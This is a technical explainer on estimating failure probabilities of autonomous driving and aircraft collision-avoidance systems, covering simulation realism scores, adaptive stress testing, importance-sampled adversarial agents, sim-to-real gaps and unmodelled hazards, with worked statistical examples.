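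A model trained only to predict recordings tends to drift. A small steering error puts a simulated car in a position that human drivers rarely occupy, where the model's next prediction is worse, and after a few seconds the car may leave the road. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) reduces this drift by letting a trained SMART model control all the road users and then rewarding it for runs that resemble real traffic.

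Their reward comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark for such models. A model receives about one second of recorded traffic, with up to 128 road users, and simulates 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds. Only one real continuation exists, so the benchmark measures how probable that continuation is according to the 32 simulated ones. It compares ten features in three groups:

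- Motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration (20% of the score).
- Interaction: collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision (45%).
- Map: leaving the road, distance to the road edge and running red lights (35%).

For each road user and feature, the benchmark sorts the simulated values into bins and finds the share in each bin. At every moment it then looks up the share for the bin that contains the real value. Ahmadi and colleagues give the score as

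score = Σ_d w_d (∏ P̂_d(k*))^{1/|V|}.

Here d is the feature, w_d is its weight, k* is the bin that contains the real value, P̂_d(k*) is the simulated share in that bin, and V is the set of road users and moments compared. The expression in brackets, with its exponent, is a geometric mean. With only two moments, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, it would be √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4.

RLFTSim scored 0.7867 on Waymo's private test data, compared with 0.7861 and 0.7856 for the next two models in Ahmadi and colleagues' comparison. The gaps are small given a standard error of about 0.0003 for similar models on the validation data. SUMO, a widely used simulator with hand-written traffic rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the benchmark, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). Waymo is not running a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards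 remain active, according to its *Challenges* page.

Hazard testers also need to steer the agents towards particular situations, but most of the highest-scoring models lack such controls. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a score of 0.7145 for a model whose behaviour testers can adjust. Ahmadi and colleagues found a smaller trade-off between control and realism when they trained their model to drive towards chosen destinations. The share of simulated road users that failed to pass within two metres of their destination fell from 16.6% to 9.2%, while the realism score on the validation data fell only from 0.7830 to 0.7819. Those destinations were places the recorded road users had reached, so they are easier to reach than the unusual ones a hazard test might require.

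### What a realism score leaves out

The realism score does not measure safety. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often than agents that had learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves, which scored 0.68 and 0.725.

In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested the score by altering recorded human driving. On recordings without collisions or off-road driving, an exact copy of the human drivers scored 0.82 and a random driver scored 0.454. Adding one collision to each of the 32 simulations reduced the copy's score to 0.57. But adding a collision at every moment of a single simulation barely changed the copy's score, because the benchmark records only whether a road user collided at all.

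In a sample of 5,000 ordinary recordings, 4.2% of the trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% went off the road. Cornelisse attributes most of these events to labelling errors. A copy of the human drivers that left out these events scored only 0.72. Ahmadi and colleagues also warn that the top models' similar scores may partly reflect defects in the measure rather than near-perfect models.

The score is also poorly suited to estimating rare failures, because it is an average over many scenes. It lies roughly between 0 and 1, so behaviour that occurs in one scene out of a million can change it by only about 0.000001, far less than the standard error. Two models could therefore have the same score even if one never produced a rare but dangerous manoeuvre, such as a sudden swerve into the next lane. A high score supports using a model for everyday traffic, but it doesn't establish that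 the model produces extreme behaviour at the right rate.

### Why a pass rate is not a probability

Like a list of failures from a search, a suite's pass rate reflects the tester's choice of situations, not how often they occur in use. Suppose a suite contains 1,000 tests from each of two classes:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 tests | 20 | 1 |
| Frequency of the situation in use | Once in 10,000 hours | Once in 10 hours |
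| Expected failures per hour | 0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.000002 | 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 |

The controller fails 20 times as often in class A tests as in class B tests, but class B accounts for 50 times as many failures per hour of use. Repairing every class A failure would raise the suite's pass rate from 98.95% to 99.95% but reduce the hourly failure rate by only 2%. Repairing every class B failure would reduce the hourly failure rate by 98%, although the pass rate would rise only to 99%.

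For any number of classes, the expected number of failures per hour is

λ = Σ_c r_c p_c,

where r_c is how often class c occurs per hour and p_c is the probability that the controller fails in it. If some failures do more damage than others, the tester multiplies each term by the average harm per failure, s_c, which gives an expected harm per hour of Σ_c r_c p_c s_c.

More class B tests would improve the estimate of λ most. One failure in 1,000 class B tests gives a 95% interval for p_B of about 0.025 to 5.6 failures per 1,000, and reducing the relative error of p_B to 10% would take about 100,000 tests. If n_c is the number of tests in class c, the variance of the estimate of λ is Σ r_c² p_c(1 − p_c)/n_c. For a fixed total number of tests, the variance is smallest when n_c is proportional to r_c√(p_c(1 − p_c)). With the rates in the table, that puts about nine of the 2,000 tests in class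 A and the rest in class B. Finding faults to repair would still require many more class A tests, because they reveal failures faster.

The calculation also requires r_c and p_c to refer to the same event. If p_c is the chance of a collision after a pedestrian steps out 12 to 21 metres ahead of the car, then r_c must be the rate at which pedestrians do that, not the rate at which the car passes people on the pavement. If one in 10,000 of those people steps out, using the second rate would make the estimated risk 10,000 times too high.

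Even with the right event, the tests in each class must follow the base distribution for that class, or the tester must correct for the difference. Simulated pedestrians that time their crossing by the car's position may enter the zone at different distances than real pedestrians do, and the controller's failure rate may depend on that distance. The classes must also not overlap, so that no failure counts twice, and together they must cover the whole operational design domain. The sum omits the risk from any hazard missing from the list, however often it occurs on the road.

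## Can agents trained to cause failures also yield a probability?

Testers usually write the goals that agents in a hazard suite pursue. A tester can instead train an adversary, an agent that learns by trial and error which disturbances make the controller fail. The adversary's runs can yield a failure probability, but only if it chooses disturbances at random with known probabilities and the tester weights each run to correct for those choices.

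### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, the adversary makes one decision per time step. It observes the state of the simulation, s_t, and chooses a disturbance, x_t, such as a gust, a sensor error or another driver's braking. The simulator then advances one step and the adversary receives a reward. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward as follows:

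- At each step before the end, the adversary earns log p(x_t | s_t), where p is the density of the disturbance in ordinary use.
- If the run ends in a failure, it earns a constant, R_E, which is zero or more.
- If the run ends safely, it loses d, the distance by which the failure was missed.

The rewards of a failing run add up to

R_E + log[p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × …].

Among failing runs, the most likely one receives the highest reward. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure. If two aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart, the adversary receives a penalty of 1,000, so it can increase its reward by choosing less likely disturbances that bring them closer.

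Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The software was a compiled program whose internal state they could not see, so their adversarial agent chose seeds for the random number generator and returned to earlier points by replaying the same seeds. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which extends the most rewarding sequences of seeds while still trying less-explored ones.

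The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an ACAS X instruction. A failure meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures from 18 of 100 starting points with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. In the two-aircraft case, crude Monte Carlo found none in the computing time allowed.

In one failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the lower one began to climb towards the other. In another, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they converged without separating vertically. The developers already knew that coordinating aircraft in pairs could cause this and were working on a fix.

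*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the method to driving and adds deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and did so more efficiently. The researchers still wanted more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians, and a tighter definition of the events to search for.

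### The most likely failure and the total probability

The most likely failure can account for a tiny share of the failure probability. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and at each step the car ahead brakes hard with probability 0.001. The controller fails if the car brakes hard at steps 50 and 51, or at any three or more steps. The most likely failing run has hard braking at steps 50 and 51 only, and its probability is about 0.9 per million. Each run with hard braking at exactly three steps is about a thousand times less likely, but there are 161,700 ways to choose the three steps. The total failure probability is about 150 per million, more than 160 times that of the most likely failing run.

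When disturbances are continuous, a single path has only a probability density, whose value depends on the units. If each disturbance is a single distance, measuring it in feet instead of metres multiplies the density of a 36-step path by roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. Lee and colleagues give a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude-crossing failure and treat it as a relative measure of likelihood.

The share of searches that succeeded is not a failure probability either, because the search started from encounters likely to become dangerous and then chose the pilots' manoeuvres to make them worse. The 18% success rate for two aircraft is about a thousand times the rate from direct simulation of a later version of ACAS X, which gave 174 near collisions per million encounters.

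### Weights that multiply over time

To estimate the failure probability p, the tester stops training the adversary and makes fresh runs. At each step, the simulator records the density of the chosen disturbance under the base distribution, p(x_t | s_t), and under the adversary's own distribution, q(x_t | s_t). The importance weight of the run is the product of their ratios:

w = [p(x₁ | s₁)/q(x₁ | s₁)] × [p(x₂ | s₂)/q(x₂ | s₂)] × … × [p(x_T | s_T)/q(x_T | s_T)].

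Delecki and colleagues show that the terms for the controller and the simulator's physics cancel, so the tester does not need to know them. The support condition still applies. An adversary that always makes its best move cannot meet it, because it never produces the other failures.

The product can make the estimate useless. Suppose the adversary shifts a normally distributed disturbance by 0.31 standard deviations at each step. The second moment of one ratio, which is the average of its square, is then exp(0.31²), or about 1.1. If the steps are independent, the second moment of the whole weight is 1.1 raised to the number of altered steps:

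| Altered steps | Second moment of the weight | Runs needed to bring the average weight within 10% of its true value of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 61 |
| 100 | About 13,800 | 1.4 million |

With 100 altered steps, half of all runs have a weight below 0.009, but a few have weights large enough to bring the average over all possible runs to 1. A small sample will usually miss those few runs.

A large second moment does not always make the estimate of p less precise, because safe runs add nothing to the estimate, whatever their weight. In the earlier normal example, the proposal centred at 5 had a second moment of 7 × 10¹⁰ but needed only 570 draws. Precision suffers when the altered steps do not affect whether the failure occurs. If only five of the 100 altered steps determine whether a crash happens, the other 95 multiply the average squared contribution of the crashes by 1.1⁹⁵, or about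 8,600, without making a crash more likely. An adversary should therefore change the base distribution only where its choices affect whether the system fails.

### Altering one car at critical moments

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied this idea to motorway driving. They built the base distribution from more than 186 million data points recorded by instrumented cars in daylight on dry roads, in two University of Michigan projects. Every second, each surrounding car performed one of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. The recordings supplied the probability of each manoeuvre in each situation.

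The researchers calculated each manoeuvre's criticality by multiplying its ordinary probability by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. They treated the tested car's software as a black box and estimated this chance using simple driving models in its place. At each step they altered only the surrounding car with the highest total criticality, and only if that total exceeded a threshold. They drew this car's manoeuvre from the base distribution with probability ε, and otherwise in proportion to criticality.

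Suppose a car in the next lane has a 0.1% chance of cutting in during the next second, and no other manoeuvre is dangerous. With ε = 0.5, the chance of a cut-in rises to about 50%. If the car cuts in, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002. If it doesn't, the weight doubles. The share ε makes this a defensive mixture, so an inaccurate driving model does not bias the estimate.

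The researchers tested two simulated cars, one built from standard driving rules and one trained by deep reinforcement learning. They altered 6.51 manoeuvres per mile around the rule-based car, or 1.7% of those made by nearby cars. Each test covered 400 metres, so it contained only about 1.6 altered manoeuvres on average. For the rule-based car, the method needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million to bring the margin of error below 30%. For the trained car, it needed 23,200 instead of 141 million. The gain for the trained car is uncertain, because the average number of tests needed over ten repetitions ranged from 2,270 to 9,400, depending on ε.

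In the altered traffic, the trained car crashed in 4.6% of tests, nearly 300,000 times as often as under the base distribution. After weighting, the rates of all five crash types matched those from crude Monte Carlo within the margin of error. At the reported crash rate, the 141 million crude tests would contain only about 23 crashes, so this check could detect only a large error.

The method would have trouble with longer journeys. At the same rate of alteration, a 25-kilometre trip would contain about 100 altered manoeuvres. If all were harmless, like the cut-in that does not happen, each would nearly double the second moment of the weight, which would reach about 10³⁰.

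### Training on the steps that matter

Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), replaced the fixed rule with a neural network that sets the probability, from 0.1% to 99.9%, that the most critical car makes its most dangerous manoeuvre. The network can therefore leave a harmless situation almost unchanged. The base distribution came from the same two Michigan projects.

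The network's reward is zero for a safe run. For a crash, the reward is the negative of the product of two weights, one for the network's current distribution and one for the distribution that generated the run. Maximising this reward minimises the variance of the estimate of the crash probability p.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because crashes are rare and almost every step contributes only noise. The researchers therefore trained the network only on critical steps, those at which the choice of manoeuvre affects the expected outcome. Suppose that the expected outcome at some step is v whatever manoeuvre a the car chooses. Training adjusts the network's distribution π along its gradient ∇, and the average contribution of that step is

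Σ_a π(a) × v × ∇π(a)/π(a) = v ∇Σ_a π(a) = v ∇1 = 0.

Leaving out non-critical steps removes noise without changing the average direction of training. In practice, the researchers identified critical steps with an approximate measure of crash risk over about the next second. In 400-metre tests on a two-lane motorway, they skipped 99.78% of steps, and 95.7% of runs had no critical step.

Feng and colleagues also found that the adversary must not learn only from runs generated by its current distribution. Since every crash has a negative reward, such an adversary can improve its score by no longer producing crashes that are difficult to estimate. When they trained one this way, crashes became more frequent during training, but the estimated crash rate was too low. They avoided the problem by generating all training runs from a fixed distribution in which the critical car made its dangerous manoeuvre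 1% of the time.

Their results, together with those from 2021, were:

| Test | Runs needed with crude Monte Carlo | Runs needed with the adversary | Reported or implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, rule-based car, 400 metres | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021, trained car, 400 metres | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023, two-lane motorway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023, three-lane motorway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
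| 2023, roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| 2023, real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023, real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

These counts exclude the training runs. The network trained on a cluster of 500 processor cores and used 60,000 time steps in each round. If the same adversary works for several controllers, a tester only has to train it once. When Feng and colleagues used the trained adversary on a second simulated car without retraining, it was still about 1,000 times faster than crude Monte Carlo.

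The comparison for the two-lane motorway used 3.15 million adversarial runs and 234 million crude runs. The crude runs gave a crash rate of 0.158 per million runs, which implies about 37 crashes and a relative error of 16%. The weighted estimate from the adversarial runs agreed with this rate. The weighted rates for separate types of crash and the weighted distributions of impact speed also matched the crude results. This is good evidence that the weighted estimate was not several times too low in that setting, but a bias of 20% could have gone unnoticed.

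The track tests had no such check, because nobody could drive 25 million laps of a four-kilometre track for comparison. In these tests, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove on real roads among virtual cars. A margin of error calculated from 156 tests would be just as small even if the adversary never produced a certain kind of crash. The researchers also used simpler traffic models on the tracks to reduce the number of tests. The car received the virtual cars' positions by radio instead of detecting them, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by perception errors.

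### Adversaries that alter every step

Delecki and colleagues instead let their neural network alter the disturbance at every step. Before the search, they train the network to reproduce the base distribution. In each round, the network generates new runs, and each new run replaces an old one with probability min(1, w̃_new/w̃_old), where w̃ is the importance weight multiplied by the method's smooth score for closeness to failure. They then adjust the network to make the retained runs more probable.

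This approach does not need a rule for recognising critical moments, because the network can learn to stay close to the base distribution when disturbances are harmless. Small errors still accumulate. If the network's mean is off by 0.05 standard deviations at each of 1,000 irrelevant steps, the second moment of the weight is multiplied by exp(2.5), or about 12. Feng and colleagues' method avoids this because each unaltered step has a ratio of exactly 1.

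The defensive mixture in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* limits the weight easily, because the method samples only starting conditions and each run has one ratio. Mixing at every step would not protect a long run, since a limit of 2 per step allows a weight of 2¹⁰⁰ after 100 steps. The tester can instead choose before each run whether to use the adversary or the base distribution throughout. If a share λ of runs uses the base distribution, the weight of a run under the mixture is

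1/(λ + (1 − λ)/w),

where w is the product of ratios for the adversary alone. This never exceeds 1/λ, however many steps the run has. An adversary fixed in advance can then supply runs for the same paper's upper bound on p, which remains loose for very rare failures.

### Implausible and unavoidable crashes

An adversary rewarded only for crashes may learn behaviour that no real driver would show. To compare training methods, Feng and colleagues trained an adversary that controlled the eight cars nearest the tested car and earned 20 points for each crash and nothing for realism. In one run, three cars surrounded the tested car and caused a crash. Other crashes are unavoidable, as when an oncoming car swerves across at the last moment. A list of such crashes gives engineers little to fix in the tested car.

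The likelihood term in adaptive stress testing reduces this problem by steering the adversary towards more likely failures. The method still returns an implausible failure if it finds no better one, and its ranking of failures is only as accurate as the base distribution. Some of the ACAS X failures required a pilot to manoeuvre sharply against an instruction before obeying it, or to climb or descend suddenly towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues considered the sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive earlier traffic alerts that the simulation left out.

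The importance weight already makes this correction in an estimate of p. If a crash requires two manoeuvres, and the adversary has made each 500 times as common, it counts as 1/250,000 of a crash. Thousands of implausible crashes need not inflate the estimate, provided that the base distribution assigns them the right probability.

A tester can also limit what the adversary may do. In Feng and colleagues' 2021 environment, surrounding cars could make only manoeuvres recorded in that situation. This restriction excludes impossible behaviour, but also real manoeuvres too rare to appear in the recordings. Crude Monte Carlo in the same simulator excludes those manoeuvres too, so agreement between the two methods cannot reveal the omission.

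Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, limited the adversary to recognisable driving styles. For cut-ins, they described a driver by three parameters, the weights the driver gives to distance, time to collision and progress. A driver who values only progress, for example, cuts in fast and close. They then searched for the style most likely to cause a dangerous event and used it as the proposal distribution, so the tester also learns what kind of driving the controller handles badly. They reported a 33% speed-up over the cross-entropy method.

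Neither approach shows whether the controller could have avoided the crash. To find that out, the tester has to compare it with a competent driver or another system in the same scenario. On the motorway, suppose a car travelling at 24 metres per second cuts in ahead of the tested car, which is travelling at 30. A driver who reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared loses 9 metres of the gap, 6 before braking and 3 while slowing to the other car's speed. That driver would avoid a crash if the car cut in 18 metres ahead, but not if it cut in 5 metres ahead.

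Lee and colleagues built this comparison into the search. Their differential version runs two simulations with the same random seeds, one with the system under test and one with a baseline. The adversary earns a reward for making the tested system fail while the baseline stays safe. They searched from 2,700 starting points, kept the ten best paths from each, and found 28 near collisions with ACAS X, from ten starting points, that its predecessor, TCAS, avoided. With the roles reversed, they found 39, from 22 starting points. In some of the ACAS X failures, TCAS kept the aircraft apart by warning both pilots earlier, so those failures were avoidable, though warning earlier also produces more unnecessary warnings.

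If the baseline fails too, the crash may still have been avoidable, since a better driver might have slowed down sooner. The comparison should therefore begin well before the danger appears, and the baseline must have no advance information about it.

A tester can use the same comparison to divide p into the risk from crashes the baseline would avoid and the risk from those it would not. After each adversarial run that ends in a crash, the tester repeats the scenario with the baseline and adds the crash's weight to the first total if the baseline avoids the crash, or to the second if it does not. The first total shows how much of the risk a controller as good as the baseline would remove. A comparison with human crash rates must include both totals, because human statistics also include crashes that the driver could not have avoided.

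## How far does a simulated probability hold in the world?

However well a tester weights the runs, a simulated failure probability describes the simulator. The real one can differ from it for four reasons:

- The base distribution may be wrong. Real drivers may cut in closely more often than simulated ones.
- Test agents may react unlike people. The simulated driver behind the tested car may always brake in time, while some real drivers are looking at their phones.
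- The simulated sensors or physics may be wrong. The camera may pick out a car that heavy rain would have hidden, or the tyres may grip too well.
- The simulator may lack a hazard altogether. If a mattress falls off a lorry and the simulator contains no mattresses, no run will include that failure.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what would happen in the world under the same conditions. It comes from errors in how the simulator models reactions, sensors and physics. The mattress is an unmodelled hazard, a way of causing harm that the simulator or its base distribution cannot produce.

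More runs reduce none of these errors, however precisely they measure the simulated probability.

### A wrong base distribution

A simple bound limits the damage from a wrong base distribution. Let r(x) be a scenario's density in real use and p₀(x) its density under the base distribution. Suppose that r(x) ≤ k p₀(x) for every scenario in which the controller fails. Then

p_real = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ g} r(x) dx ≤ k ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ g} p₀(x) dx = k p.

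The real failure probability is therefore at most k times the simulated one. Safe scenarios contribute nothing to either integral, so the base distribution can be badly wrong about them without affecting the bound.

In the earlier cut-in example, 1 in 1,000 cut-ins left a gap of less than five metres, and the controller failed in 1% of those, so p was 1 in 100,000. If cut-ins this tight are four times as common in reality but otherwise similar, k is 4 and the real probability is at most 4 in 100,000.

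A value of k is harder to justify for extreme scenarios. Take the earlier controller that fails when a standard normal variable X exceeds 5. If the real spread is 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability is 2.7 per million instead of 0.29, more than nine times as high. The ratio of real to simulated density is 8 at X = 5 and 21 at X = 6, and it keeps growing, so no finite k bounds it unless something limits how large X can be.

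Recordings help little with such rare scenarios. Zhao and colleagues had an unusually large set of 173,692 recorded lane changes. Suppose a simulator generates a dangerous kind of cut-in once in a million times, but none appears in the recordings. By the rule of three, its real frequency could still be as high as 17 per million, so the recordings alone cannot justify a k below 17. More recordings would narrow this range, and the tester could then adapt the old estimate to a revised distribution by multiplying each run's weight by r(x)/p₀(x), without repeating the simulations.

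The bound accounts only for errors in the base distribution. It assumes the simulator gives the correct outcome for every scenario, and no finite k exists if the controller fails in real scenarios that the simulator never generates.

### Agents that react unlike people

Suppose the tested car and the car behind it are both travelling at 20 metres per second, 25 metres apart, and the tested car brakes sharply. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay, the gap shrinks by 20 metres for each second of delay, so the cars collide if the driver takes longer than 1.25 seconds to react. A simulation in which the driver always reacts in one second gives a crash probability of zero, but if 5% of real drivers take longer than 1.25 seconds, the real probability in this situation is 5%.

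A tester could try to extend the density-ratio bound to this error by treating each reaction as part of the scenario, but the ratios then multiply over time, as importance weights do. If real drivers are up to 1.1 times as likely as simulated ones to make any given response, k can reach about 13,800 after 100 responses. If a simulated agent always reacts in one second, every other reaction time has zero probability in the simulator, so no finite k exists.

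For people whose behaviour depends strongly on the controller, He and colleagues propose the more cautious approach of assuming the worst responses that the law and domain knowledge allow. They would use distributions fitted to data only for things that hardly depend on the controller, such as weather. This avoids having to know how likely each response is, but the estimated risk can be far too high. For example, if the assumptions always allow the driver behind to fail to brake, nearly every sudden stop in the simulation ends in a crash.

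Better models of people reduce the error. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which generates crashes in four stages: a driver forms an intention, becomes aware of the risk, responds to the emergency and collides. CrashSim matched the proportions of these stages in real crashes more closely than competing methods did, and its simulated drivers mostly braked, as real drivers do. Because this comparison starts from crashes, it tests whether they unfold realistically but not whether they happen at the right rate.

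*Knowing When to Move* (2026) discusses evidence-accumulation models and cites a reference model of human collision avoidance that Waymo announced in June 2026. In an evidence-accumulation model, the simulated driver gathers noisy evidence of danger and acts once it reaches a threshold, so reaction times vary from run to run. A reference model helps testers judge whether a person could have avoided a crash. To estimate a crash rate with one, they would also need to know how often real drivers are slower or less attentive than the model.

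### Wrong sensors and physics

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) criticises earlier scenario tests for ignoring perception or representing it with a single correction factor. A single factor cannot describe failures that depend on the scenario, such as those of a camera that works well on most roads but fails when the sun is low. These failures may also coincide with other dangers.

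One way to allow for such errors is to make the threshold stricter. Suppose that the simulated and real safety measures never differ by more than γ in the same scenario. A real failure, with f_real ≤ g, then requires f_sim ≤ g + γ, and so

p_real ≤ P₀(f_sim(X) ≤ g + γ).

For example, if simulated and real times to collision differ by at most 0.3 seconds, the tester counts every simulated run that comes within 0.3 seconds of a crash. If the base distribution is also wrong, the right-hand side must be multiplied by k, which must hold for these near misses as well as for the failures.

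This bound requires the difference to stay within γ in practically every scenario. If the difference exceeds γ in a share α of real scenarios, the tester must add α to the bound. An α of one in 1,000 would make the bound useless for showing that a failure probability is below one in a million.

Learned simulators add their own errors. A world model is a neural network that generates what a vehicle would see next. It is usually trained on recorded drives, nearly all of which ended safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested whether such models can generate collisions. Starting half a second before a recorded crash, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of their simulated futures, compared with 86% for the paper's own model.

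On routine clips from the same collection of accident videos, the new model generated a collision in 8% of futures, compared with 2% for the other two. On nuScenes, a separate set of ordinary driving recordings, none of the models exceeded 1%. These rates may be low enough for comparing possible manoeuvres, but they are much too high for estimating rare failures. Even at 1%, a million routine futures would contain 10,000 false collisions, which would obscure the few that represented a real risk.

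### Simulation-gap functions

A simulation-gap function puts an upper limit on the difference between two models of a system, and lets that limit vary with the system's state. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a short set of equations with a detailed simulator whose results vary at random. For a state x, such as a robot's position and heading, and an input u, such as a speed command, they look for a function γ for which

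|average next state in the simulator − next state in the equations| ≤ γ(x, u).

They construct it as follows:

1. Choose sample states close enough together that every possible state lies within a distance ε of one of them.
2. Apply every allowed input in each sample state, run the simulator many times (1,000 in their robot test), and average the results.
3. Fit a function that is at least as large as every measured difference plus a safety margin.
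4. Add a second margin, δ, for random error and a term Lε for the states between the samples, where L limits how fast the quantities involved can change from one state to the next.

The confidence comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution of the random error. If the variance of one run is at most M, the probability that the average of n runs differs from its true value by more than δ is at most M/(nδ²).

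The method assumes that this variance has a known limit, that L is finite and that the set of inputs is finite, but the researchers estimated both M and L from data. A finite L is the hardest assumption to accept for driving, because a small change in position can decide whether two cars collide, and their speeds change abruptly when they do.

In a test with a small wheeled robot, a controller designed with an earlier gap function, which ignored randomness in the simulator, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. A controller designed with the new function hit none in 1,000 runs. The claimed 95.95% guarantee applies to the average trajectory, which can pass between two obstacles even if some individual runs hit them. The proof also limits the chance of error for only one state and input at a time, so the confidence that the bound holds along a whole trajectory is lower. By the rule of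 three, 1,000 runs without a collision imply a collision probability below 0.3% with 95% confidence.

Despite the title, the method measures the gap between the equations and the simulator, not between the simulator and the world. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave measurements on real systems to future work. The earlier *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) also compares a mathematical model with a simulator, using a neural network for γ.

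A tester could in principle replace the simulator with a real robot, but would then have to return the robot to each sample state and repeat each input many times. This is feasible for a pendulum in a laboratory but not for a car among pedestrians, because the pedestrians' intentions are part of the state and the tester cannot reset them.

### Correcting simulation with paired real tests

A tester can also run the same scenario in simulation and on a test track, and use the difference to correct a much larger simulated sample. Let Sᵢ be 1 if the controller fails in the simulated version of test i, and Yᵢ be 1 if it fails in the real version. With N simulated runs and n paired tests drawn from the same distribution, the corrected estimate is

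p̂ = S̄ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ),

where S̄ is the share of failures in the large simulated sample. This is the control variate that Iyanda and Arief used, with the simulator in place of the classifier, so a poor simulator makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The paired tests must reproduce the real scenarios faithfully, including the way people react.

For a large N, nearly all of the variance comes from the paired tests and is about d/n, where d is the probability that the simulated and real outcomes disagree. Suppose the real failure probability is one in a million and the outcomes disagree in one out of 2 million scenarios, which would be very good agreement. A relative error of 10% would still require 50 million real tests, compared with 100 million without the simulator.

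A developer may have 200 paired tests with no failures on the track or in simulation. The correction to the simulated failure probability is then exactly zero, and so is its standard error as calculated from the sample. By the rule of three, the real and simulated outcomes could still disagree in up to 1.5% of scenarios, so these zeros do not fully confirm the simulator. If the simulated failure probability is one in a million, that 1.5% is 15,000 times as large. One failure on the track would have raised the estimate from one in a million to about one in 200.

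Testing only dangerous scenarios solves half of the problem. The real failure probability has two parts:

p_real = P(simulated failure and real failure) + P(simulated success and real failure).

Suppose the simulated failure probability is one in a million, and the tester stages 100 simulated failures on a track, sampled in proportion to their probability under the base distribution. If the real car fails in 70 of them, the part of the risk that the simulator detects is about 0.7 per million. The rest comes from scenarios that look safe in simulation, which are far too numerous to stage. Even 10,000 real tests of such scenarios without a failure would only put an upper bound of 300 per million on this part.

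Comparing a graded safety measure gives more information per test. If the real time to collision averages 0.2 seconds shorter than the simulated one, the tester can detect this from a few dozen pairs of real and simulated tests, without any crashes. But 200 pairs are enough to estimate only the typical difference and perhaps the worst one in a hundred. To choose a γ that fails less than once in a million scenarios, the tester has to assume a shape for the tail of the distribution.

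### Unmodelled hazards

Philip Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of oddities into regular problems. A fleet of ten cars can succeed by avoiding collisions, but the operator of 100 cars also has to deal with towed vehicles, wet concrete and utility poles in the middle of the street.

Under Koopman's heavy-tail argument, fixing these problems may not be enough. Suppose two fleets each meet ten surprises per million miles. The first fleet's surprises come from ten types that each occur once per million miles. The second fleet's come from 100,000 types that each occur once per 10 billion miles. Both fleets drive 10 million miles, record about 100 surprises, and add every type they have seen to their simulators and training data. The first fleet has then dealt with practically all of its risk from surprises, while the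 second has removed about 0.1% of its own and will keep meeting new surprises at almost the same rate.

Counting repetitions shows which kind of fleet a developer has. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If the observations are miles, the result estimates how often per mile the fleet will meet a type it has never seen. To see why, suppose that type j occurs at random λⱼ times per mile and that the fleet drives T miles. The probability of seeing this type exactly once is λⱼT exp(−λⱼT), and the probability of never seeing it is exp(−λⱼT). Therefore

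expected number of types seen once / T = Σⱼ λⱼ exp(−λⱼT) = expected rate of unseen types.

In the first fleet, almost every type occurs several times, so the estimate is close to zero. In the second, about 100 types occur once each, so the estimate is ten per million miles, the same as the original rate.

Suppose a test fleet drives 2 million miles and records 40 events that its simulator could not have produced. Engineers sort them into 14 types. Six types occurred once, two occurred twice, and the other six account for the remaining 30 events. The estimated rate of events of unseen types is 6 per 2 million miles, or 3 per million. Its standard error is √(n₁ + 2n₂)/T, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of types seen once and twice and T is the distance driven, which comes to 1.6 per million. Even if the engineers fix all 14 types perfectly, they should expect about three events of unseen types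 in the next million miles. If one such event in 100 killed someone, this would add three deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the American death rate.

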